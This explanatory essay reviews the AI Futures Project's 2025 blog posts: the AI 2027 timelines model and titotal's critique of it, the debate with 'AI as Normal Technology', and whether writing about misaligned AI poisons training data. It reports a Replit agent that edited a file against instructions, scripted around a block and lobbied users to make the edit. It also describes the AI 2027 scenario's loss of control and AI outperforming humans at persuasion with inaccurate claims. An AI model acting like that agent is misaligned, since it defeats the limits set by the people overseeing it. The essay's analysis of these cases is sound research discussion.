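# The AI Futures Project blog, July to September 2025: its replies on normal technology, scenario writing and AI policy

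## AI 2027, its timelines model and the dispute over that model in mid-2025

The AI Futures Project is a small research nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI. Its first major release was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published on 3 April 2025 that follows the technology step by step from 2025 onwards. Its five authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten; Thomas Larsen; Eli Lifland; and Romeo Dean. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the forecasting model that the team published to support the scenario's dates.

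The AI Futures Project's *Our first project* summarises the scenario, in which AI agents spread by 2026, AI takes over all coding in early 2027, and an intelligence explosion follows late that year. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up further. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, humanity loses control in 2027 and is extinct by 2030. The "slowdown" ending is more hopeful.

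Lifland gave the team members' median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as 2028 to 2032, all later than the year in the scenario's title, in the AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027*, a post of 28 June 2025. By AGI the group means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, though he thought 2027 the most likely single year. A forecaster's median can fall after the year they think most likely when their distribution has a long tail of later years. Lifland's median was roughly 2032, with a 15 to 20% chance of AGI by 2027. In April, Alexander had told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to think of the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

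The project's blog carried three posts between July and September 2025, according to a dated list from the AI Futures Project. "We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy" (18 July) defended writing about dangerous AI. "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (24 July) answered the view that AI will spread slowly and stay under human control, as earlier technologies did. The third post (22 September) assessed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The dispute over the timelines model began in June and took place mainly off the blog, on forums, the critic's site and a separate notes site that the project runs.

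### How the timelines model works

The model estimates when an AGI company will have a "superhuman coder" for its own use. The project defines an AGI company as a firm on course to be among the first to build AGI, and a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The model uses two methods, which both repeat a calculation many times with parameters drawn at random from probability distributions, so each gives a spread of dates.

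The first method extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks and recorded which ones AI models could finish. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes 80% of the time. In early 2025 the longest such horizon was about 15 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months in 2024 and 2025, though the faster rate is based on few data points.

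Each forecaster then chose the horizon that would correspond to a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work, while Lifland chose ten years because METR's tasks are easier to define than a real engineer's work.

How long the climb takes depends on the shape of the curve. Under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. Lifland put 45% on superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and a further 10% of the simulations had growth slowing down. The central settings, which titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, took from the code, are a first doubling of 4.5 months and that 10% reduction. The second doubling then takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and *n* doublings together take

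*T* × (1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ) / *r*

months, where *T* is the first doubling time and *r* the reduction. Ten doublings take about 29 months. At a constant pace they would take 45. As *n* grows the sum approaches *T*/*r*, which is also 45 months with these numbers, so infinitely many doublings fit into the time that ten would need at constant speed. Solving for the horizon after *t* months gives

15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58)

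and this expression goes to infinity at month 45.

Doubling 15 minutes ten times gives 256 hours, almost exactly Jurkovic's month and a half. Reaching Lifland's ten years takes a little over six more doublings, which would add about 28 months at a constant doubling time but fewer than eight on the superexponential curve. Two forecasters can therefore set thresholds for a superhuman coder that differ by a factor of about eighty and still get similar dates, provided both use the superexponential curve.

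The model then adds some months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and shortens the whole timeline because AI tools speed up the research that produces the next AI. In Lifland's median settings, algorithmic progress runs at about 1.1 times its unaided pace at the start and 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. Even the "exponential" branch therefore grows faster than exponentially in calendar time.

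The forecasters preferred the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning engineering. The forecaster estimates when AI will score 1.5 on it, about the level of the best human, then follows the time-horizon curve further and adds time for five remaining gaps between doing well on a benchmark and doing an engineer's job. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) report in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that, with Lifland's settings, the first method gave a median of August 2027 and the second December 2028. Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030 because he expected most of what the model left out to cause delay.

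### The critique and the replies

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, posted the critique on 19 June 2025, eleven days after Lifland had put a revised model online. Most of it concerns the April version. Lifland checked the text for factual errors before it went up. He and Kokotajlo first answered in a comment, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and published their full reply in December 2025.

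The criticism focused mainly on the superexponential curve. "Superexponential" describes any curve that rises faster than an exponential, and the April write-up gave little reason for choosing one that reaches infinity on a fixed date. For 2030, the formula gives a complex number. To show how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve, titotal fitted two curves, each with three free parameters, to METR's eleven data points. Both match the past closely, but by 2030 one reaches an infinite horizon and the other gives a horizon of a few months.

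Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this demonstration and conceded that they had not thought enough about the curve before publishing. Lifland withdrew one argument for it, that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal had pointed out that a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is, so the shorter delay was evidence against the curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo also agreed that the recent stretch of fast progress in METR's data was weak evidence. But they thought the 45% probability they had given the curve was too low.

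Lifland and Kokotajlo's case starts from the definition of a time horizon. METR measures a task by the time humans need for it. An AI that outperforms humans at tasks of every length would never fall below 80% success, however long the task, so its horizon would be infinite. If a finite amount of computing power and research is enough to build such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, because exponential growth never reaches infinity. titotal had found infinite horizons absurd, since read literally they describe a task that would take a person forever. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal was treating the horizon as a measure of intrinsic difficulty, while they use it to compare AI with people. They also argued that long tasks depend on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, and that these abilities carry over between long tasks better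 than the specialised knowledge that short tasks need.

The argument from infinity shows that the curve bends somewhere on the way to superhuman AI, but the April forecast also depended on the bend being under way at tasks of 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition is that the bend becomes substantial at tasks of weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied, the results also suggested that the formula is too aggressive at short horizons. He kept the formula because he lacked a better simple one, but lowered his central estimate of how much each doubling time shrinks from 10% to 8%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that change alone would move the point of infinity from 45 months to 56.

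titotal's next complaint follows from the algebra: *T*/*r* does not contain the starting horizon. A Reddit user had run the code with a start of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. That adds about 36 doublings, or thirteen years at a constant 4.5 months each. The likeliest date for a superhuman coder still came out in mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that the starting horizon should not be lowered without also changing the doubling time. How easy a doubling is depends on the level of capability, so a lower horizon today should go with a longer doubling time today, which moves the whole curve later. If the present horizon were 7.5 minutes, for instance, the doubling to 15 would take 5 months (4.5 divided by 0.9) and the horizon would reach infinity at month 50. The nanosecond test therefore does not refute the model. The forecast in this branch then depends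 entirely on *T* and *r*. The model's 80% range for the first doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, puts infinity 25 to 90 months away. The April version treated *r* as known exactly, but Lifland's June revision gave it a range too. The April version also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, and he and Kokotajlo thought that adding uncertainty there would change little.

Titotal found an outright error in the model's fit to past data. Run backwards, the model put the speed of AI research in 2022 at about 0.6, on a scale where 1 means no help from AI. This would mean that AI tools had been slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster. The superexponential curve, once adjusted for the model's research speeds, also fit METR's historical measurements badly.

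The cause was a bug in the code, which interpolated the whole multiplier between 1.1 and 8.5, giving 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at that point and keeps it from falling below 1 in the past. With the fix, the superexponential curve fits the old data much better and the exponential one fits worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo said that the good fit was largely luck, as they had not tested it before publication. The fix removes an objection to the curve but adds little evidence for it, because the historical series is short and METR combined three different sets of tasks to produce it.

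Two further complaints concerned presentation. The write-up of the second method showed a logistic curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the code does not use this fit and that each forecaster sets the date by hand. Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031, while the fitted curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. The forecasters had published their adjusted dates, and titotal withdrew a claim that the parameter was missing. The forecasters clarified the text and dropped RE-Bench from their next model.

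The other was a graph of rising time horizons on the AI 2027 website, which Kokotajlo and Alexander had reused online to show new AI models landing on the predicted line. The line did not come from the timelines model. Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised, and later also found a coding error that made the line climb too steeply in 2025. They argued, correctly, that a trajectory from the actual model would have made the new data look more favourable to short timelines, though readers in spring 2025 had no way to know this.

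titotal and Lifland also disagreed about whether such a model should guide anyone's decisions. titotal held that people should not base life choices on a model without strong conceptual grounds or empirical testing. Lifland replied that people have to make those choices anyway. Someone deciding whether to start law school has to act on some view of when AGI will arrive, and refusing to name a probability usually amounts to assuming that it is far off. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply by a third party, made a similar argument while accepting much of the critique; its writer had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. This argument justifies publishing an uncertain model but does not address how certain the model looked. The team later added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

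Together, the fixes moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. They included corrections prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own. Fixing only the bug that titotal exposed moves the median by nine months. A forecast that moved by more than two years under inspection was weak support for any particular year, but a 30% chance is still far too high to ignore, so 2027 remained plausible.

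### How the forecasts moved afterwards

The two main forecasters' median dates for AGI moved later through 2025 and then earlier again. Most of the dates below are from the AI Futures Project's January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| 28 June 2025 | 2028 | about 2032 |
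| July 2025 | no new figure | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | no new figure |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier |

Only Lifland's July 2025 revision of his forecast bears directly on the critique. He attributed it to corrections to the model and to "downlift", apparently meaning evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down. He moved his forecast to 2035 because of early results from a rebuilt model, which the project released on 31 December 2025 and which drew on some of titotal's points. Kokotajlo gave a different reason in November 2025, saying that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. In January, several newspapers reported the change as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027, partly because they compared the year previously given as most likely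 with a new median.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace; an update in July raised this to about 75%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, had reached 74.5% by mid-2025 against a forecast of 85%, while OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the $18 billion predicted. The blog Second Thoughts objected that benchmarks and data-centre construction raised the average, and that the speedup of AI research, which drives the scenario, was only 17% of the forecast. A reply from the project's side noted that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

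The grade most relevant to the dispute with titotal is the one for time horizons. These had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central model run that matches the scenario, and at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph. The model therefore did well in its first year, but the graph, which is what most people saw, showed growth that was too fast. This result cannot settle the argument over the curve, because with the central settings two doublings take 8.55 months on the superexponential path and 9 months on the exponential one, and METR's noisy measurements could not reveal a two-week difference.

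In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave earlier dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After METR revised its measurements and new models stayed on the fast trend, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. These changes were based on data, which a faster exponential would explain as well as a superexponential. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, the kind of intuitive adjustment that titotal had criticized.

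By August 2026 the team preferred to forecast timelines by extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers at AGI companies, with company revenue as another guide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed two "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method: nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to full coding automation, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, which leads to very different predictions. titotal had raised the second point fourteen months earlier.

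The largest shift came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human research team working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would reach their standard for AGI before 2028.

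Their main evidence was a METR investigation of Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that METR spent eleven weeks on it, with access to internal data and staff, and estimated that scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current extra speed, but called the guess very uncertain. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original speed of 1 gives the acceleration of about 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used, which would put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. METR's public report omits the evidence for its view that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

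This last revision barely depends on the curve that titotal criticised. One of the new estimates assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, with no further acceleration, and reaches the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027. The project's model had not predicted the news. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7 speedup by November. titotal was right that the modelling was too weak to rely on heavily, but it turned out to predict progress that was too slow, so the critique was not a good reason to dismiss 2027.

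## The reply to "AI as Normal Technology"

Two weeks after AI 2027 came out, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor presented a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades and stayed under human control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and diffusion, the spread of those products into use. They argue that benefits and harms mostly arrive with use, and that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. Electric dynamos did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

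Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project on 24 July 2025 in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disputes six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, but traces most of the disagreement to the forecast that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that arguments based on its current limits will then stop applying.

### How fast AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from high-stakes decisions. They had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, such as committing a crime or mistreating a child, and found that most rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models are hard to test for every situation that will arise. The health-records company Epic had a sepsis-prediction tool whose inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It did well in internal tests but missed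 two thirds of cases in hospitals.

On everyday use, "AI as Normal Technology" cites a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week averaged over all workers. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI makes an assisted hour 25% more productive. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults after three years, but they were expensive, and comparing their adoption with generative AI's ignores hours of use. One of the survey's researchers told the Harvard Gazette in 2024 that generative AI could spread quickly because people already had computers and the internet. In 2025, a YouGov survey cited in Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* found that 56% of American adults used AI tools but only 28%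 did so weekly.

Alexander answers that the boldest adopters determine how quickly AI is adopted, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious. He cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62% of programmers used AI to write code, and use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Alexander is a doctor, and he describes colleagues who type in a treatment plan and ask the model what they have missed, which they can do without their hospital's approval.

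The figure for doctors is weaker than it looks because the survey covered only physicians who already used language models, as a commenter on the AI Futures Project blog pointed out. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Alexander in a guide to their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They consider asking for a second opinion sensible, since even an unreliable tool can catch errors.

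Use by individuals doesn't refute the original claim, which was about decisions that organisations hand to a model. A doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision. Alexander's examples do expose a gap in the argument, though. Narayanan and Kapoor expected testing and regulation to slow AI's entry into dangerous work, but a chatbot can influence a diagnosis without passing any of the checks that a hospital would apply to a sepsis tool.

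In a footnote to his post, Alexander concedes that a recent study found AI made programmers less productive. The study was METR's randomised trial of July 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. Alexander calls the result "hilarious if true" and argues that if a harmful tool spreads this fast, a useful one will spread faster. But if people adopt a tool that slows them down, the number of users is a poor measure of its effect, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's point.

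METR's later findings support Alexander. A follow-up in early 2026 suggested a speedup, although METR considered the estimate unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do their tasks without AI. Its investigation of Anthropic in November suggested a speedup much more strongly.

That finding bears on Alexander's strongest argument about diffusion, which is that the AI 2027 scenario requires quick adoption only by the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies face little regulation and know the tools better than anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does not discuss military AI. The reply is right that slow adoption by hospitals and insurers would do little to delay an intelligence explosion inside an AI company.

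By spring 2026, heavy use of AI had still not visibly changed trends in the wider economy. GDP growth was average and US unemployment was below 5%. The journalist Derek Thompson noted that employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable. He quoted the researcher François Chollet's remark that AI could not yet do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end.

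### Speed limits on progress

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars similarly improved by collecting data as they drove, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, and new knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people.

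Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. He argues that self-driving cars took decades because AI learns too little from each example, and he sees no reason AI could never match or exceed humans at this. A commenter who had taught motorcycling objects that learners steer correctly by instinct, without anyone explaining how, so they may be relying on inherited skills. Someone replies in the thread that a learner's experience with 999 tasks helps with the thousandth, and that AI could benefit in the same way.

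The answer works for driving, where the obstacle was the number of examples. In drug research, a more efficient learner might need fewer trials, but a trial that measures survival after five years still takes five years. Alexander suggests that AI could learn social science from ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of daily conversations. This solves only part of the problem, because conversations cannot replace an experiment that nobody has run.

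He misreads his opponents on research into AI itself when he says they admit that the field is moving very fast by all metrics. They cited the growing number of papers but questioned whether it amounted to progress, since AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. His reply is stronger on their prediction that automation will increase gradually, without a sudden moment of self-improvement. His own forecast has no sudden moment either, because an exponential curve is continuous even when it becomes very steep.

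The two sides still disagree about whether faster research would produce AI that can get around the outside limits. Alexander expects a superintelligence to do so, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks that lie outside the system. They add in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. METR's measurements at Anthropic support Alexander's claim about faster research, but his claim that AI would get around the outside limits has yet to be tested.

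### Superintelligence and the two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor consider "superintelligence" a confused idea because intelligence has no agreed definition across species and does not fit on a single scale. They prefer to focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which humans have always increased with tools. In their view, AI is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people who are using AI.

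Alexander responds with a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. It is unclear whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. A commenter objected that size has three simple dimensions, each of which can grow without limit, while intelligence has many and may have a ceiling. The analogy rebuts the charge that the word is meaningless, but it cannot show that superintelligence is possible.

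Narayanan and Kapoor make the disagreement testable by naming specific tasks. In chess, they say, a human working with a machine can do little better than follow its advice. They expect few other tasks to be like chess, because in many areas chance limits how accurate anyone can be, and trained people are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

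Alexander sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. Forecasting improved when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", unusually accurate amateurs, and again when websites learned to combine many people's predictions. Alexander argues that at each stage someone could have mistaken the current best for the best possible. A commenter replied that such improvements get smaller over time, citing the mile record, which runners have cut by fewer and fewer seconds, and Einstein, who was not vastly cleverer than Newton although he came from a far larger population.

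The exchange that followed was about what limits human ability. If geniuses from Aristotle to Einstein cluster at a similar level, the cause could be a limit on thought itself or just the size of the human skull, and only a limit on thought would apply to AI. Shrinking improvements in sport are therefore weak evidence against superhuman machines. Alexander's history of forecasting is equally weak evidence for them, because a field that keeps improving may still be approaching a limit. He concedes in a footnote that forecasting could already be at its maximum.

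Narayanan and Kapoor complained that he had answered a claim about biology that they never made. They think the limit moves as data and tools improve, and that advances in AI raise human performance too. This makes the prediction harder to test, because if the human team may use the best AI, an AI working alone can win only when people would make its forecasts worse, as they would in chess.

The main evidence on how well AI forecasts comes from ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Epoch AI says its questions are drawn from prediction markets and generated from databases such as Yahoo! Finance, so many are not about geopolitics. Forecasters receive a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, so lower is better. In the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters led the best models by 0.017,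 about a year of AI progress, and the institute projected parity for November 2026. But by July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already level with the superforecasters, though not clearly ahead.

Good Judgment, the firm that organises superforecasters, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* because the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single model with the median forecast of a crowd, which usually beats the crowd's individual members. The crowd is the right comparison for this prediction, since Narayanan and Kapoor specified teams.

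Market prices are harder to beat. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 ForecastBench entrants it examined had reliably beaten the market price supplied with the question. An AI system from Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest. The system presented in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also trailed the market, but averaging its forecasts with the market's improved on the market alone, so its forecasts contained information that traders had missed. *AI forecasting in 2026* covers a separate series of contests, in which professionals stayed ahead of bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of those leads was not statistically significant.

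Alexander has declared the matter settled in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. That goes too far, because this prediction allowed for parity and ruled out only a meaningful AI lead. But the human advantage has disappeared on the main benchmark, and the scores show no sign that AI has stopped improving. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should give a fairer comparison.

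AI has clearly outperformed people at persuasion, though on a different task from the one in the prediction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary recruits did and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament. It beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing.

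Slowing the AI to human speed and shortening its messages to about 50 words closed the gap between it and the debaters it had beaten, but using the AI to coach them did not. The AI made roughly 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. Most of these effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

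None of this tests whether AI can make people act against their own interests. People lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already set aside an earlier experiment with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity willingly. The study also covers only text conversations between strangers. Their prediction therefore remains untested, but the study weakens the reasoning behind it. They had thought that human persuaders were near the limit of what is possible and that speed mattered in few real tasks. In the study, AI was much more persuasive than skilled humans, apparently because it can write faster.

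### Control, speculative risks and distant risks

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control advanced AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. They would rely on audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns and strict limits on what each system can access. Alexander accepts these measures for AI near the human level but doubts they would work on anything much stronger. He borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password protects you from ordinary criminals and nothing protects you from Mossad. Alexander says this is why spy agencies take care that their own agents are loyal, and he wants the same care taken with AI.

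The reply succeeds only if AI becomes far more capable than people assisted by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor state this condition, and they add that AI will be easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. The persuasion results make it less safe to assume this, because the people who audit an AI may have to talk to it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected companies to prove a system reliable in minor roles before trusting it with major ones. Alexander's counterexample is Grok, the chatbot on X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025 and was soon back in service.

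Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense. Alexander calls the distinction incoherent because forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of one before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. His objection fails because people can disagree about the size of a risk while agreeing that it exists.

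Alexander's other objection, that a risk shouldn't be dismissed because it is speculative, is much better. In early March 2020 some commentators dismissed the risk of a pandemic because the forecast depended on unproven assumptions, but waiting for proof would have meant acting too late. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a speculative risk, the asteroid YR4, supports him. Astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth and responded by tracking it, because uncertainty over whether a danger is real is a reason to investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor call for more research too, but also argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Alexander answers that argument only briefly, in an appendix, by asking whether their own concern about AI entrenching discrimination would pass the same test.

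The last dispute is about the more distant future. Narayanan and Kapoor see little use in planning beyond the world they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have planned for electricity. Alexander guesses that they have 50 to 100 years in mind and points to climate change and antibiotic resistance, where earlier action would have been cheaper. He is right that a long delay does not justify doing nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor never proposed that. Their essay recommends early-warning systems and defences that would help in any future. Alexander ends by calling them "maybe 75% allies".

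### The search for common ground

In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they felt he had mostly talked past them. His central question was self-improvement, which they consider secondary. They also doubted that a middle position was possible, because each side has its own account of how technology affects society and combining parts of both may produce a contradictory view. They concluded that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

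Two months later, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed eleven points on which Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft, had attended a workshop in July where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. Asterisk published the statement, which defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. Everyone agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all.

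They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They supported transparency rules and outside audits. Narayanan and Kapoor still expected control to work without alignment, while the AI 2027 authors expected it to fail as AI became superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought strong AGI would need slow feedback from the real world.

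Ordinary economic statistics cannot yet show which view is right, because both sides should expect steady employment in 2026 if AI is normal until strong AGI arrives. Progress inside the AI companies is a better guide, and the agreement about that has already weakened. All five signatories thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but a year later the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave AGI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028.

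Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their thesis while conceding more about what AI can do. In *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticised Google for withholding the prompt, code and logs behind its claim, but accepted mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. In another essay that month, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan explained that their case for slow effects on jobs does not extend to misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. To counter misuse, they rely on society to strengthen its defences. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, since rivals can match the leading models within months, but they think testing before release could give defenders useful time.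 Their advice on misuse therefore depends on how quickly governments and companies can build those defences, and they concede that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for them.

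## Whether writing about dangerous AI does harm or good

Some readers worried that publishing AI 2027 could help cause the disaster it describes. A language model learns by predicting text, much of it from the internet. If the AIs in that text usually deceive or kill people, the model may learn that this is how an AI behaves. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who posts as TurnTrout, raised this worry in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He wanted companies to change their training data. He later told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the effect was still "pretty hypothetical". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, went further, warning that publishing a description of a threat may make AI more likely to carry it out.

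Scott Alexander and the rest of the AI Futures Project team answered the question of whether writing about dangerous AI does harm or good in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* on 18 July 2025.

### The case for post-training

The team's theoretical argument starts from how companies build a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Post-training then rewards helpful and honest answers, and a newer stage rewards whatever solves problems in mathematics, coding and similar fields. The team thinks post-training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude 4 mostly behaved like the assistant Anthropic had trained it to be, and very little like the Terminator. It also seemed to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most people who write on the internet don't share.

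The team expects problem-solving training to matter more over time and to create its own dangers. At the software company Replit, an AI agent edited a file despite instructions not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a script to get around the block and then tried to persuade users to make the edit. Agent-4, the AI in the team's scenario, goes wrong in the same way, because its training rewards success at hard tasks above everything else.

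The team cites an Epoch AI analysis suggesting that reasoning training would grow from between 1% and 10% of computing power to 50% by 2026. They admit they know of no formal argument linking a training stage's share of computing power to its share of influence on values. The link is doubtful, since a small amount of training can change behaviour a lot.

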